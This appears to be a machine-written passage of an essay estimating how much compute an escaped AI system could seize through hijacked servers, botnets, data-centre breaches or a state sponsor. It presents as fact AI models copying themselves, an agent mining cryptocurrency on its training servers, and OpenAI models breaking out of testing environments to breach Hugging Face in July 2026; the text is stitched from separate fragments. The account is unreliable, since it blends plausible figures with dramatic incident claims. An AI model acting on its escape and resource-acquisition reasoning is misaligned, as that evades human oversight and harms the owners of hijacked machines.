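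If the world has 50 million H100e, one copy would need 7.5 H100e, or about one server with eight H100s. If the least secure 0.1% of servers had average compute per server, they would hold 50,000 H100e, enough for more than 6,000 copies.

The worst-guarded servers almost certainly have less compute than average. The largest hijacked cluster in ShadowRay 2.0 had more than a thousand machines and at most 48 H100e. If every Ray server that Lumelsky and Elbaz found exposed to the internet had one A100, the total would be 72,000 H100e, so an intruder would need most of them to reach 50,000. If the worst-guarded servers have a tenth of the average compute, the same 0.1% gives 5,000 H100e and about 670 copies. That would still be five times the record.

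A forum post from 2026 argues that owners won't be so careless with chips that can run the best models, because those chips are too valuable. It forecasts that rogue agents will never hold more than 1% of the compute used for running AI. But 1% of all AI chips sold is 500,000 H100e, almost twice the high case.

### Whether past records are a good guide

The people behind every capture in the combined table wanted money, prestige or a cure for a disease. A system using compute for its own purposes would not stop adding machines when they were no longer profitable. It could also use machines that criminals ignored, since a processor that earns 5 cents a day from mining may still be worth using to run another copy of itself.

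AI may also be making break-ins cheaper. Bogaart and colleagues report a controlled test in which an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model studied patches that had not yet reached users and worked out which flaws they fixed. Firefox has more than 200 million users. A browser attack usually requires the victim to visit a web page, so it doesn't spread by itself as a worm does, but it removes much of the cost of infecting PCs one by one.

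Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reports that Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, showed AI models copying themselves to other machines without human help. The group's director, Jeffrey Ladish, warned that soon nobody might be able to shut down a rogue AI. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, called many such test environments "soft jelly" and doubted that the results would carry over to real networks.

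Defenders have AI too, and software companies can fix a flaw once for everybody. But the Firefox test depended on the delay between publishing a fix and installing it, and finding flaws faster doesn't shorten that delay.

Several people in the survey by Halstead and Righetti doubted that four months' access to a model before its open release would give defenders enough time. Respondents typically estimated that the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 would roughly triple if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop the powerful attacks that worms need. This estimate comes from only about 20 people and concerns damage, not the number of machines an attacker could keep.

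Many organisations are slow to defend themselves. A security consultant in a 2026 forum discussion estimated that two in three companies could not hold out for more than a few weeks against a targeted attack by a moderately skilled criminal group. The consultant had already lowered the estimate to allow for the fact that clients often call only after an attack.

Even a large error in the number of infected PCs would change the ceiling little. In the middle case, each infected PC provides on average 0.0012 H100e of usable compute for small models. Reaching 500,000 H100e, or 1% of the chips sold, would take about 420 million PCs, some 40 times the largest botnet and a fifth of all the computers in Anderson's count. For large models it would take 5 billion PCs, more than exist.

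A system that got past the security of data centres would need far fewer machines. If it took the same 60% share that hijackers took, it would need 830,000 H100e of hijacked chips, under 2% of the stock. The low ceiling for large models therefore depends mainly on data-centre security and very little on how many home computers an AI could infect.

### What would void the ceiling

All three cases assume that the system starts outside the large data centres. A system that misused a large data centre from the inside would face none of the limits on memory, connections and time online. Colossus 1 alone has about 300,000 H100e, more than the high case. One percent of OpenAI's computing power in December 2025 was 17,000 H100e in well-connected servers, seven times what the middle case provides for large models.

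AI companies already give their models access to company machines. Greenblatt noted in the 2024 debate that a company might by default give its AI systems wide powers with few controls, which could be dangerous even if the systems were not capable enough to survive outside the company. Alibaba's ROME agent mined cryptocurrency on the servers that were training it.

A larger incident followed in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of their testing environments and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI's agents also reached other companies' systems. The incident shows that a developer can fail to notice for weeks what its models are doing, though not that models can keep control of a data centre.

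A government sponsor would also remove the ceiling, because it could supply chips, electricity and legal protection, which the smugglers' customers in China had. Chinese companies hold about 5 million H100e if their 10% share of the world's chips since 2022 still applies. That is about 18 times the high case.

A government might also help without meaning to. Wijk pointed out that if the United States and its allies started confiscating gaming cards, other countries might adopt looser rules to attract AI researchers who resented the controls. Ngo compared escaped AI systems to North Korea's weapons programme, a smaller problem that the United States and China could solve if they were willing to settle their own rivalry. That comparison assumes that no state with large data centres, including these two, decides that the escaped system is useful.
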